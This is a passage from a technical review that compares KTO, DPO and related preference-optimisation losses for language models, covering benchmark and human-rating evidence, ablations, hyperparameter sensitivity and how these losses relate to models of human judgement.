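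GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements 68.7 per cent of the time for KTO and 65.9 per cent for DPO. Because GPT-4 and the human judges both usually preferred the model's reply to the reference, unrelated judgements with the same win rates would match about 57 per cent of the time for KTO and 52 per cent for DPO. GPT-4's choice therefore predicts a particular person's choice only somewhat better than chance.

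The human study covers one fairly small model, one dataset and no specialist questions, and it didn't compare KTO's replies directly with DPO's. If the Bradley-Terry model held, the two win rates would imply that people prefer KTO's reply to DPO's 62 per cent of the time. But Bakshi and colleagues found that such predictions are least accurate for versions of the same model, which these two are. It is also unclear from the paper whether both versions went through SFT first, which matters because DPO performs badly without it.

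A direct comparison of KTO and DPO would need about 780 human judgements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 55 to 45 preference. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a modification of DPO, reports a human trial of about that size, but the trial did not include a KTO model. For each of 1,000 prompts, five raters compared replies from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained with DPO and the other with the modified method. A majority of raters preferred the modified method's reply on 59.4 per cent of prompts. When GPT-4.1 compared the two models, it preferred the modified method only 52.9 per cent of the time.

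Here too, people look more decisive than the LLM judge, but much of the gap comes from counting majority votes, which magnify small preferences. If each rater independently prefers the new reply 55 per cent of the time, a majority of five will prefer it 59 per cent of the time. The individual raters' preference rate in this trial may therefore have been close to GPT-4.1's, which had a standard error of 1.7 points.

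### LLM judges

#### The KTO paper's own tests

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a larger comparison on four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined Anthropic's dialogues, OpenAssistant and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. GPT-4 judged each model's replies against reference replies for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

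After SFT, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every model size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the gap was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum capacity before the two methods perform differently. That capacity can't depend on parameter count alone, because the 12-billion-parameter Pythia showed no difference and the 7-billion-parameter Llama did. In an earlier test with the same models and data, preference training barely improved on SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so there was little room for either method to outperform the other.

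The Llama result mostly concerns training without SFT. Without it, DPO made replies much longer, and the models rambled and invented whole conversations. A judge told to consider conciseness will mark such replies down. KTO kept replies at about their previous length, and the two larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. That is a practical advantage, but the published recipes described earlier run SFT before DPO, and the two methods performed similarly in that setting.

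KTO also did well with less data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90 per cent of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B, leaving one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, and raised the weight on desirable examples to compensate. The model still beat one trained with DPO on the full dataset.

In a second test, KTO received only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, so none of the original pairs remained. This removed 72 per cent of the training data. KTO's win rate against reference replies was 63.1 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent when it used all the data and 60.0 per cent for DPO. The 3-point lead over DPO is within the margin of error, but KTO matched DPO with 28 per cent of the data.

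Unbalanced data may hurt more when desirable examples are the scarce ones. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* varied the ratio of the two labels for a KTO-style loss and found that the model benefited more from desirable examples than from undesirable ones. The model trained on all the data had an adjusted win rate of 65.9 per cent against the model it started from, as judged by an LLM. That experiment did not compare the method with DPO.

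#### Independent tests

Jung and colleagues obtained a much worse result for KTO. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on Anthropic's dialogues, after SFT on the preferred responses, and used GPT-4 to measure how much each method improved on the SFT model. KTO's improvement was about half of DPO's. They don't report a similar shortfall on UltraFeedback, the other dataset they used.

The most detailed comparison is in *SimPO* (2024), which proposes another preference loss and tests it against many existing ones on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in two settings. In the Base setting, the researchers ran SFT themselves and then trained on UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setting, they started from released chat models, generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst.

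The table gives three of the results. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions and does not correct for length. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and a program can check the answers.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, KTO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, KTO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, KTO |
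|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 15.1 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 21.8 | 38.5 |
| Mistral Instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 Base | 18.2 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 26.4 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

DPO scores higher than KTO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four rows, by 2 to 7 points, and on Arena-Hard in three of the four. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on both benchmarks.

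*SimPO* also reports scores on MT-Bench, where an LLM judge rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. Which method scores higher depends on the judge. GPT-4 Turbo rated DPO's model above KTO's in three of the four settings, but the older GPT-4 rated KTO's higher in three. Most of these differences are 0.1 or 0.2 points, and *SimPO* warns that small gaps on MT-Bench may be random.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives MT-Bench ratings for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. DPO averaged 9.05 and KTO 8.78. Nearly all of the gap came from Mistral, where DPO scored 8.9 and KTO 7.9. On the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, the two methods were within 0.1 of each other.

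#### A close relative of KTO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses under one training procedure. KTO wasn't among them, but a loss called APO-Zero was. With r for the log-ratio, its loss on a preference pair is

−σ(β r_w) + σ(β r_l)

This is KTO's loss on the two responses in a pair, up to a constant, with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. The two losses coincide whenever KTO's estimate of the reference point is zero, its minimum.

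On an easy task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, APO-Zero's summaries beat the references in 92.6 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and DPO's did so in 91.2 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 19.0 on Arena-Hard and APO-Zero scored 17.3, each with a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

That gap is small, but it fits a wider pattern. Four of the eight losses, including DPO, depend on the difference between the two responses' scores, while the other four, including APO-Zero, score each response separately. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the losses that compare responses did better as a group on every measure. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, none gives a larger gap, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Mistral 7B showed the same separation, but the 3-billion-parameter model showed no clear difference.

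Gorbatovski and colleagues offer an explanation based on model capacity. Suppose a preferred response already has a scaled score of 3 and the rejected one has 1. DPO pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.12 in each direction, so their average doesn't change. APO-Zero pushes the preferred score up with a force of 0.05 and the rejected one down with a force of 0.20, which also lowers the average for the prompt. Lowering the average doesn't improve the ranking, and they argue that it takes up capacity the model could have used on harder pairs. The model has capacity to spare on an easy task, but too little for either kind of loss on a very hard one. They support this explanation with small controlled experiments, but it remains a hypothesis about large models.

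KTO's pushes are unequal in the same way, so the explanation would apply to it too. Its moving reference point could reduce or increase the effect, since the whole batch shares one estimate of that point.

### Accuracy on preference pairs

Researchers can also measure, without a judge, how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this ranking accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Unlike the accuracy in the bound by Wills and colleagues, it doesn't depend on the reference policy.

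Most of the tested models, all trained with DPO or RLHF, ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for example, ranked 42 per cent of one set correctly, or 54 per cent after a correction for length. The correction matters because preferred responses are usually longer, and a longer text has a lower probability. A model that perfectly minimised the DPO loss, given the true share of raters who preferred each response, would have ranked about 98 per cent correctly.

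The reference policy explains much of the shortfall. Let c be the number of nats by which the reference favours the rejected response. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only if the DPO loss on it is at most

−log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1, the loss on the pair must fall from 0.693 to 0.313 if c = 10, and to 0.007 if c = 50. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that gaps of that size are common. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum.

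KTO might achieve higher ranking accuracy than DPO. Suppose that training closes a 50-nat gap by raising the preferred response by 25 nats and lowering the rejected one by 25, with the reference point at zero and β = 0.1. DPO's push on the pair has then fallen to about 1 per cent of its initial strength, because it depends on the combined change of 50 nats. KTO's push on each response is still at 28 per cent, because it depends only on that response's 25-nat change. These figures follow from the formulas, but there seems to be no published measurement of KTO's ranking accuracy.

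Even if KTO clearly fit human preferences better than DPO, that wouldn't show that people prefer the text it produces. Chen and colleagues followed a model through DPO training, measuring how accurately it ranked stored responses and how often its own answers won when GPT-4 judged them. Both measures rose at first, but once the model had moved far from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

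### Task benchmarks

KTO's most striking results come from tests with known answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the SFT version of Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback. One version of KTO used only one response from each pair, which halved its data.

| Benchmark | SFT only | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
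| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (LLM judge) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO's average is 39.9, against 36.1 for DPO. The gain is large for mathematics and reasoning, negligible for knowledge and programming, and negative for TydiQA, which the shorter table in the body of the paper omits. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which would fit a sample of 200 questions. With a sample of that size, the 95 per cent interval for KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K would run from about 4 to 23 points.

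*SimPO* partly confirms the result. KTO scored well above DPO on GSM8K in two of the paper's four settings and about the same in the other two. But in one of the settings where KTO led, both methods made the model worse at mathematics. Llama 3 Instruct answered 68.7 per cent of the questions correctly before preference training, 57.0 per cent after KTO and 49.8 per cent after DPO.

UltraFeedback is a general dataset, so these experiments measure how learning to chat affects mathematical ability as a side effect. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead trained on pairs of worked mathematics solutions and checked the final answers automatically. APO-Zero and the other losses that score responses separately did about as well as losses that, like DPO, compare the two responses when the model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but consistently worse when it had 14 billion parameters. KTO's advantage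 on GSM8K may therefore not carry over to training on data that teach mathematics directly.

### How tuning changes the winner

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran all methods at DPO's default learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. They found that KTO is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that its best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. For models with 8 billion parameters, they recommend 0.000005, ten times the DPO default. By their own account, most of their experiments ran KTO at too low a learning rate.

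That doesn't mean the comparison was unfair to KTO alone. *SimPO* happens to repeat one of the KTO paper's experiments almost exactly. Both start from Mistral-7B after SFT on the UltraChat dataset, train on UltraFeedback, and use AlpacaEval 2. These are the win rates without length control:

| Training | Ethayarajh and colleagues | *SimPO* |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.8% | 12.5% |
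| SFT, then KTO | 12.5% | 9.1% |

The two papers start from nearly identical SFT models but rank DPO and KTO in opposite orders. DPO added 1.4 points to the SFT model in one paper and 6.3 in the other. *SimPO* searched for the best learning rate and β for each method, and used a different optimiser and batches four times as large as the other paper's. Since DPO's gain differed by 4.9 points between the papers, a gap of 3 or 5 points between DPO and KTO could come from the settings alone.

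*SimPO* tested KTO with learning rates only up to 0.000001, a fifth of what the KTO paper recommends, so it may have missed KTO's best result. But a higher rate might not have helped on AlpacaEval 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 10.6 per cent for Llama 3 8B after SFT and KTO at the recommended rate, while the corresponding model in *SimPO* reached 14.2 per cent. The experiments differ in other ways, but one likely reason for the lower win rate is that Ethayarajh and colleagues chose their recommended settings with benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K in mind.

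The best learning rate also depends on β. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each loss, most of them with four learning rates. In every Llama and Mistral experiment, APO-Zero did best at the lowest rate, 0.0000003, with β between 0.001 and 0.01. A β below KTO's default of 0.1 lets the policy move further from the reference model, so it may partly substitute for a higher learning rate. KTO's supposed need for a high rate may hold only when β is near its default.

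Few comparisons explore both settings this thoroughly. Jung and colleagues used the same settings in all their experiments, which could account for some of KTO's poor results on Anthropic's dialogues. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) compares DPO with KTO and three other losses on emotional-support conversations. It uses DPO's training parameters for all five and adjusts only settings specific to each method, such as β and KTO's two weights. Reusing one method's parameters is a reasonable way to save computing time, but it tends to favour that method.

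Two of the papers misprint KTO's loss, so it is safer to check these experiments against the code. In the loss that Jung and colleagues print, whether training raises or lowers a response's probability depends on which side of the reference point the response lies, regardless of its label. *SimPO* prints a wrong sign that would make undesirable responses more probable. Both papers report that KTO improved chat performance, so the errors are probably only in the text.

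### Where the findings agree

The table brings together the comparisons with known data and settings. "DPO's defaults" means that KTO ran at DPO's standard learning rate.

| Source | Model | Training data | Judge or test | Tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Mistral 7B | OpenAssistant | People | DPO's defaults | KTO 72.9%, DPO 62.1% |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4B to 12B | Three datasets | GPT-4 | DPO's defaults | No significant difference |
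| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Llama, 7B to 30B | Three datasets | GPT-4 | DPO's defaults | Similar after SFT, KTO ahead without it |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Zephyr SFT, 7B | UltraFeedback | GSM8K | DPO's defaults | KTO 53.5, DPO 40.0 |
| Jung and colleagues | StableLM 1.6B, Mistral 7B | Anthropic dialogues | GPT-4 | Same settings throughout | KTO gained about half as much as DPO |
| *SimPO* | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Separate search for each method | DPO ahead in all four settings |
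| *SimPO* | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K | Separate search for each method | KTO ahead in two settings, about level in two |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | Arena-Hard | Separate search for each method | DPO 19.0, APO-Zero 17.3 |

The sources agree most clearly on GSM8K, where KTO scored higher than DPO or about the same in all five comparisons after training on UltraFeedback. They also agree that the choice of loss matters little for some smaller models, with neither method clearly better on the Pythia models or the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

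For chat, the comparisons that tuned each method separately favour DPO or its group, usually by small margins. They all used LLM judges, and UltraFeedback's labels also come from an AI system, so these experiments measure how well a method learns one model's preferences, as judged by another model. The only human ratings favour KTO, but they come from a different dataset, OpenAssistant, and from a comparison that did not tune each method separately. These results don't show that people favour KTO while LLM judges favour DPO, because GPT-4's judgments of the same OpenAssistant replies also favoured KTO.

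Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is naturally binary, especially when one label is much rarer than the other, and their evidence supports this. They call the choice less clear for preference pairs. They expect DPO to do better when the data contain little noise or intransitivity, and they suggest that noise in UltraFeedback helps explain why KTO did better there. But in *SimPO*, DPO outperformed KTO on the same data with nearly the same starting model. The labels were just as noisy, so noise can't fully explain KTO's advantage in Ethayarajh and colleagues' results.

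## Is the model of human judgement what makes a loss work?

A loss can succeed for reasons its designers didn't have in mind. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that losses such as DPO and KTO "work in part because they reflect human biases in decision-making". They also trained versions of KTO that each lack one of its features, which gives us a way to test this. If reflecting these biases helps, a version less like prospect theory should do worse, and there should be no simpler explanation for the drop in performance.

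### Taking KTO apart

The altered versions started from the same SFT model as the full loss, Zephyr, and trained on the same data, UltraFeedback.

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KTO loss | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 31.2 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 29.0 |
| No reference policy | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 | 36.8 |
| Concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.6 |
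| Identity value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 33.6 |
| DPO, for comparison | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.5 |

Every change lowers the scores for mathematics and reasoning, which Ethayarajh and colleagues take as support for their design. The results on the other two tests are less consistent. The identity version beats the concave one on AlpacaEval 2, and three of the four altered versions beat the full loss on TydiQA. Some of the differences are also small. If the GSM8K scores come from 200 questions, fixing the reference point at zero means eight fewer correct answers.

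That version still has a reference point, fixed at zero, so a response counts as a gain if training has made it more probable. This is arguably closer to the 1992 experiments, where the reference point was having won or lost nothing. The comparison tests where the reference point should be, and the moving one did slightly better. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the moving reference point "exists purely to control the loss saturation". If it has risen to 10 nats along with most responses, and β = 0.1, a response at 10 nats gets the full push. With the reference point at zero, the same response would get only 79 per cent of it. This is a good reason to have a baseline, and it doesn't depend on how raters feel.

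The version of KTO without a reference policy treats all responses as equally probable before training. It scores a response by its current probability instead of by how much training has changed that probability. Prospect theory basically claims that people judge changes and pay little attention to final states, yet this version came within a point of the full loss on BIG-Bench Hard, though it needed careful tuning, with λ_D set to 1.75.

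The concave version of KTO provides the best evidence that the model of human judgement matters. It replaces the logistic function with its logarithm, so sensitivity to losses grows with their size, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that it shrinks. Scores fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. But the change also gives the most weight to the examples that the model scores most wrongly. Some of these are probably mislabelled, so reduced robustness to noise would also explain the drop.

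Evidence from preference pairs favours the noise explanation. In SymPO, Nishimori and colleagues made the opposite replacement in DPO without appealing to prospect theory, and its lead over DPO grew when they flipped some of the labels. Apart from its reference point, the concave version of KTO is also the cross-entropy loss that Jung and colleagues derived for binary feedback, so in this experiment the derived loss did worse than the heuristic one.

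With the identity version of KTO, which makes value a straight line, the BIG-Bench Hard score collapses to 6.1. It is hard to draw a psychological lesson from this result because the change removes several things at once. In KTO, the reference point and the reference policy affect a training step only through the slope of the value curve. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so both drop out of the gradient, and training pushes every response equally hard throughout. The loss also has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making undesirable responses ever less probable, which could damage any model.

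Another setting, β = 0.01, helps to separate the effect of curvature from that of saturation. The logistic curve is then almost straight near the reference point, and 50 nats away its slope is still 94 per cent of the maximum, but it does eventually flatten. This version scored 54.0 on GSM8K and 49.8 on BIG-Bench Hard, far better than the linear version, which never flattens. This suggests that saturation matters more than curvature, though the strength of the evidence depends on how far the rewards moved in each run.

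Kahneman and Tversky's own curve, with its exponent of 0.88, is closer to the straight line than to the logistic function. A direct test would be to smooth out the curve's steep part near zero and train with it. The curve should do about as well as the logistic function if human-like value is what helps, but badly if saturation is. Nobody seems to have published a result from such a test.

The loss-aversion settings are easier to interpret. These runs kept λ_U at 1 and varied λ_D:

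| λ_D | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Setting λ_D to 0.5 gives undesirable responses twice the weight of desirable ones, the closest of these settings to the median student's loss aversion of 2.25. It lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard by 22 points. Equal weights did best on both tests, as the theory of symmetric losses would suggest for balanced data. KTO attaches its weights to labels, not to actual losses, so this is an imperfect test of loss aversion, but it provides no evidence that imitating human loss aversion improves a model.

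### Human-aware losses against others

Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared two human-aware losses, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two losses that don't meet their definition, conditional SFT and SLiC. SLiC trains the model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one by a fixed margin and adds an imitation term. They used the same Pythia and Llama models, data and GPT-4 judge as in their comparison of KTO with DPO.

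The human-aware losses did at least as well as the other losses at every model size, but the gap was significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. The only models that won at least half of their comparisons were Llama 13B and 30B trained with human-aware losses.

This is decent evidence about the four methods tested, but only weak evidence about human-aware losses as a family. If the four had finished in random order, the two human-aware losses would still have taken the top two places one time in six. The groups also differ in that both human-aware losses compare the policy with a frozen reference policy, while the other two losses don't. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say whether being human-aware is useful, because both classes of loss are so diverse.

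More surprisingly, offline PPO matched DPO on every model except Llama 30B, where it fell significantly behind, though it was sensitive to its settings. The method gives the preferred response in each stored pair a reward of +1 and the rejected one −1, instead of generating and scoring new responses. Clipping removes the incentive to make a token in a preferred response more than four times as probable as it was, or a token in a rejected response less than a quarter as probable.

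Offline PPO has no model of how people choose. It also lacks PPO's usual guarantees, which, as *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) points out, require responses sampled from the current policy. Its success on the smaller models is weaker evidence, because no method improved much on SFT there. Pythia 12B and Llama 13B are more informative, and on those models offline PPO did about as well as DPO, whose loss is fully derived from a choice model.

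Offline PPO and KTO both give little or no further push to a preferred response that has already become much more probable, and only a weak push to one that has become much less probable. This shared behaviour requires no psychology. In offline PPO, a preferred token that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability gets about a tenth of the initial push.

### Humanline and the perception of probability

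The experiments so far concern how people value outcomes. The other half of prospect theory describes how people distort probabilities. Liu and colleagues use it to explain why online methods, which generate new responses during training, usually outperform offline methods, which use stored ones.

Their argument starts from a person's perceived probabilities, ω, for what a model might write. The model's utility to that person is the average value of its responses under ω. If the training responses instead come from a distribution Q, the average value under Q differs from this utility by at most

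V √(2 KL(ω ‖ Q))

where V is the largest absolute value that any response can have. Fresh responses follow the policy's actual probabilities, which people distort but roughly track. Stored responses from a much better or worse model could be further from what people perceive. On this view, a training program should choose or adjust its data to match human perception, and it doesn't matter where the data come from.

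The resulting method, Humanline, replaces the reference policy every k steps with the policy from one step earlier. It also limits each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5, so a token's probability counts as having changed by a factor of between about 0.22 and 4.5.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge on AlpacaEval 2. Online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training for all three methods, and offline GRPO ran more than six times faster than online GRPO. The changes didn't make up for poor data, as training on the quarter of responses with the lowest probability under the initial model gave significantly worse results than training on the rest.

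Updating the reference policy was the more important change, since without it the models did about as badly as with ordinary offline training. Limiting the log-ratios also helped, because without the limit the models still fell short of online training.

The method's connection to human perception is weaker than its results. Liu and colleagues first derive a rule that rejects tokens at random, with the amount of randomness set by γ, the parameter for probability distortion. Human values of γ lie between 0 and 1. The paper then adds a second parameter and lets both parameters grow without limit, which removes the randomness and gives ordinary clipping. The resulting formula no longer contains the human value of γ, and the clipping range from −1.5 to 1.5 came from experiments.

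The derivation also gives each response a weight of about p^γ, which assumes that all the responses more extreme than it have almost no probability in total. This can be true only of the most extreme responses. If 1,000 equally likely responses were all weighted this way, with γ at its 1992 value of 0.61, the weights would add up to nearly 15 instead of 1.

The gain from updating the reference policy also has a more mechanical explanation. When the reference is only one step old, most log-ratios should be close to zero. DPO's weight on each pair then stays near 0.5, KTO operates on the straight middle part of its curve, and neither loss pulls the policy back towards the original model. Stored examples keep their influence as training goes on. This explanation can't be complete, because limiting the log-ratios would make no difference if they all stayed small. But it would explain why three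 losses with different shapes benefited similarly.

It also fits the instability that Liu and colleagues report. In their mathematics experiment, training collapsed when they updated the reference at every step but worked when they updated it every 12 to 24 steps. They could then generate new responses 64 times less often, and a small Qwen model still answered 59.3 per cent of the test problems correctly, the same as with online training. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception could matter even here, because the model reasons in human language. But a program checked the answers, so optimisation seems a more likely explanation.

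### Can any loss go with any choice model?

DPO has a different explanation for its success, which is that it fits a model of how people choose. Zhou and colleagues ask how much the particular model matters. They rebuild DPO from three parts:

- A penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This determines how a response's reward depends on the policy's probabilities. DPO uses the KL divergence, which produces the log-ratio.
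- A choice function F, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability of choosing the first response. DPO uses the logistic function.
- An increasing function ψ, which turns a reward gap u in favour of the chosen response into a loss, ψ(−u). In DPO, this loss is log(1 + e^(−u)).

The penalty must belong to a broad family called the Bregman divergences. The term that depends only on the prompt still cancels for any member of this family.

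The choice function F must increase, and F(u) + F(−u) can be less than 1, in which case the remainder is the probability that a person declines to choose. This is much more general than Bradley-Terry, but it still gives every response a single score. It therefore rules out the 70 per cent triangle, because A's lead over C would have to be larger than its lead over B yet produce the same probability.

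Zhou and colleagues' main theorem is that any ψ can be paired with any such F, because some strictly proper loss always connects them. The proof constructs this loss. A proper loss for a choice between two responses has two parts, one for each possible choice. The first comes from ψ and F, and the second follows from the requirement that the loss be proper.

As an example, take σ(−u) as the loss on a pair, which is KTO's curve applied to DPO's score gap, and let F be logistic. Let q be the predicted probability that a person chooses the second response. The charge when someone chooses the first is then q, and the construction gives q − log q as the charge when someone chooses the second. If 80 per cent of people choose the first, the expected loss is

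0.8q + 0.2(q − log q) = q − 0.2 log q

which is lowest at q = 0.2, the true share.

But the training program never uses the second charge, so it doesn't minimise the proper loss. It applies ψ to every recorded choice, which makes the charge 1 − q when someone chooses the second response. As with KTO's loss, the expected loss is then lowest at an extreme, which here is the prediction that everyone chooses the first response. DPO doesn't have this problem, because its two charges are the same function with the responses swapped.

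It is possible to work out what training does aim for. If a share p of people choose the first response, the expected loss has a minimum only where the gap u satisfies

p / (1 − p) = ψ′(u) / ψ′(−u)

For DPO's loss, the right-hand side is e^u, so u equals the log-odds, as in the Bradley-Terry model. For the exponential loss e^(−u), it is e^(2u), so the policy would learn a gap half as large. The choice of loss therefore determines which preference probabilities the policy's scores represent, even if the developer never specifies a choice model.

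Zhou and colleagues conclude that the human choice model "vanishes" and that developers can forget about it. They are right that developers can write down a loss without one. Bradley-Terry isn't needed to remove Z(x), and it isn't the source of the log-ratio either. They prove that if each response's reward depends only on that response's own probability, and there are more than two responses, the penalty must be the KL divergence. However, interpreting the trained scores as preferences still requires a loss and a choice function that match.

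In a toy experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested a loss very different from DPO's. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on three versions of a non-convex loss. An LLM judge preferred these versions to the exponential loss in 44.6, 54.5 and 53.0 per cent of comparisons. The experiment shows that a loss doesn't have to be convex to work, but not that these losses improve on DPO's.

### SimPO, AlphaPO and DiscoPOP

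Some successful losses keep much less of DPO's derivation. SimPO has no reference policy. Its score is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and it requires the preferred response to lead by a margin γ:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Averaging keeps long responses from scoring lower merely because they are long. Suppose a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −80 and one of 300 tokens has −210. The short response has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average, at −0.7 per token compared with −0.8.

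Without the reference policy, the identity that connects DPO's scores to rewards no longer applies. The margin also changes the score gap that minimises the loss. With γ = 1, a 60 per cent preference leads to a gap of about 0.73, which corresponds to a preference of 67.5 per cent under Bradley-Terry.

Zhou and colleagues justify both features after the fact. The average log-probability is the best single summary of the tokens' probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. They interpret the margin as letting people decline to choose. With γ = 1, each of two equally good responses would win 27 per cent of the time, and 46 per cent of people would decline. But their framework also assumes that nobody declines to choose between a response and an exact copy of it. The score difference is zero in both cases, so the model must give the same probability of declining in both.

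Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, consider length normalisation crucial to SimPO's improvement on DPO. They keep it but replace the logarithm with a family of curves:

r(x, y) = β (1 − π_θ(y|x)^(−α/|y|)) / α

As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's score. With other values of α, versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had AlpacaEval 2 win rates that were, in relative terms, 7 to 10 per cent higher than with SimPO and 15 to 50 per cent higher than with DPO. Earlier researchers had tried similar curves in DPO without length normalisation and found no benefit, and no theory of judgement predicted that combining such curves with length normalisation would work.

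DiscoPOP goes further still, because a language model proposed the loss. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the winning candidate, which blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one. With u for the scaled difference in log-ratios, it is

(1 − σ(u/τ)) log(1 + e^(−u)) + σ(u/τ) e^(−u)

The loss has an odd shape. At τ = 0.05, for example, it falls to 0.79 at u = −0.12, rises to 0.88 at about u = 0.07, and then keeps falling. Training starts at u = 0, where the loss is rising, so a pair trained alone would move in the wrong direction and settle with the rejected response slightly ahead, unless a large step carried it past the peak. The loss nevertheless performed consistently well on tasks held out from the search. Because it isn't monotonic, it falls outside even Zhou and colleagues' framework, as does IPO's squared loss.

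*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches a family of loss formulas on simulated control tasks, then transfers the result to language models. This is more cautious than DiscoPOP's search, which optimised the loss directly on the final task. *AutoPref* (2026) has a language model write preference losses for networks that solve combinatorial problems, and keeps the losses that score best after short training runs.

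### Is it worth grounding a loss in a model of people?

One argument for grounding a loss in a model of human judgement is that the model's assumptions can be tested. Bakshi and colleagues could check Bradley-Terry against people's votes, and their results give developers reason to be careful with closely related models. KTO's assumptions about value, which it measures in nats, are much harder to test.

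A known target also makes failures easier to trace. When DPO drives a rejected response's probability towards zero, researchers can use the derivation to trace the problem to having only one label per pair, which suggests possible remedies. If DiscoPOP's loss failed on a new dataset, they could adjust the formula but would have no assumption to examine.

*Unified Preference Optimization* shows how stating an assumption can reveal a mistake. Its method adds other goals, such as avoiding toxic text, to an existing preference loss. Badrinath and colleagues derive it by assuming that the preference loss alone would lead to the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, and they suggest that the derivation works for Kahneman and Tversky's model as well as for Bradley-Terry. They then build the method on KTO, which doesn't satisfy the assumption because KTO's target doesn't depend on the size of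 the majority. They report good results, so the method evidently works, but the derivation can't be the reason.

This example also supports the opposite view. Correctly deriving a loss from an account of human judgement doesn't show that the account is true. Nor does a good benchmark score, since losses with incompatible premises, or none, often score about the same. Developers mostly want a model that people like, and they can measure that without knowing why a loss works. On this view, prospect theory was useful to KTO as a source of ideas, and it doesn't matter much whether it describes raters accurately.

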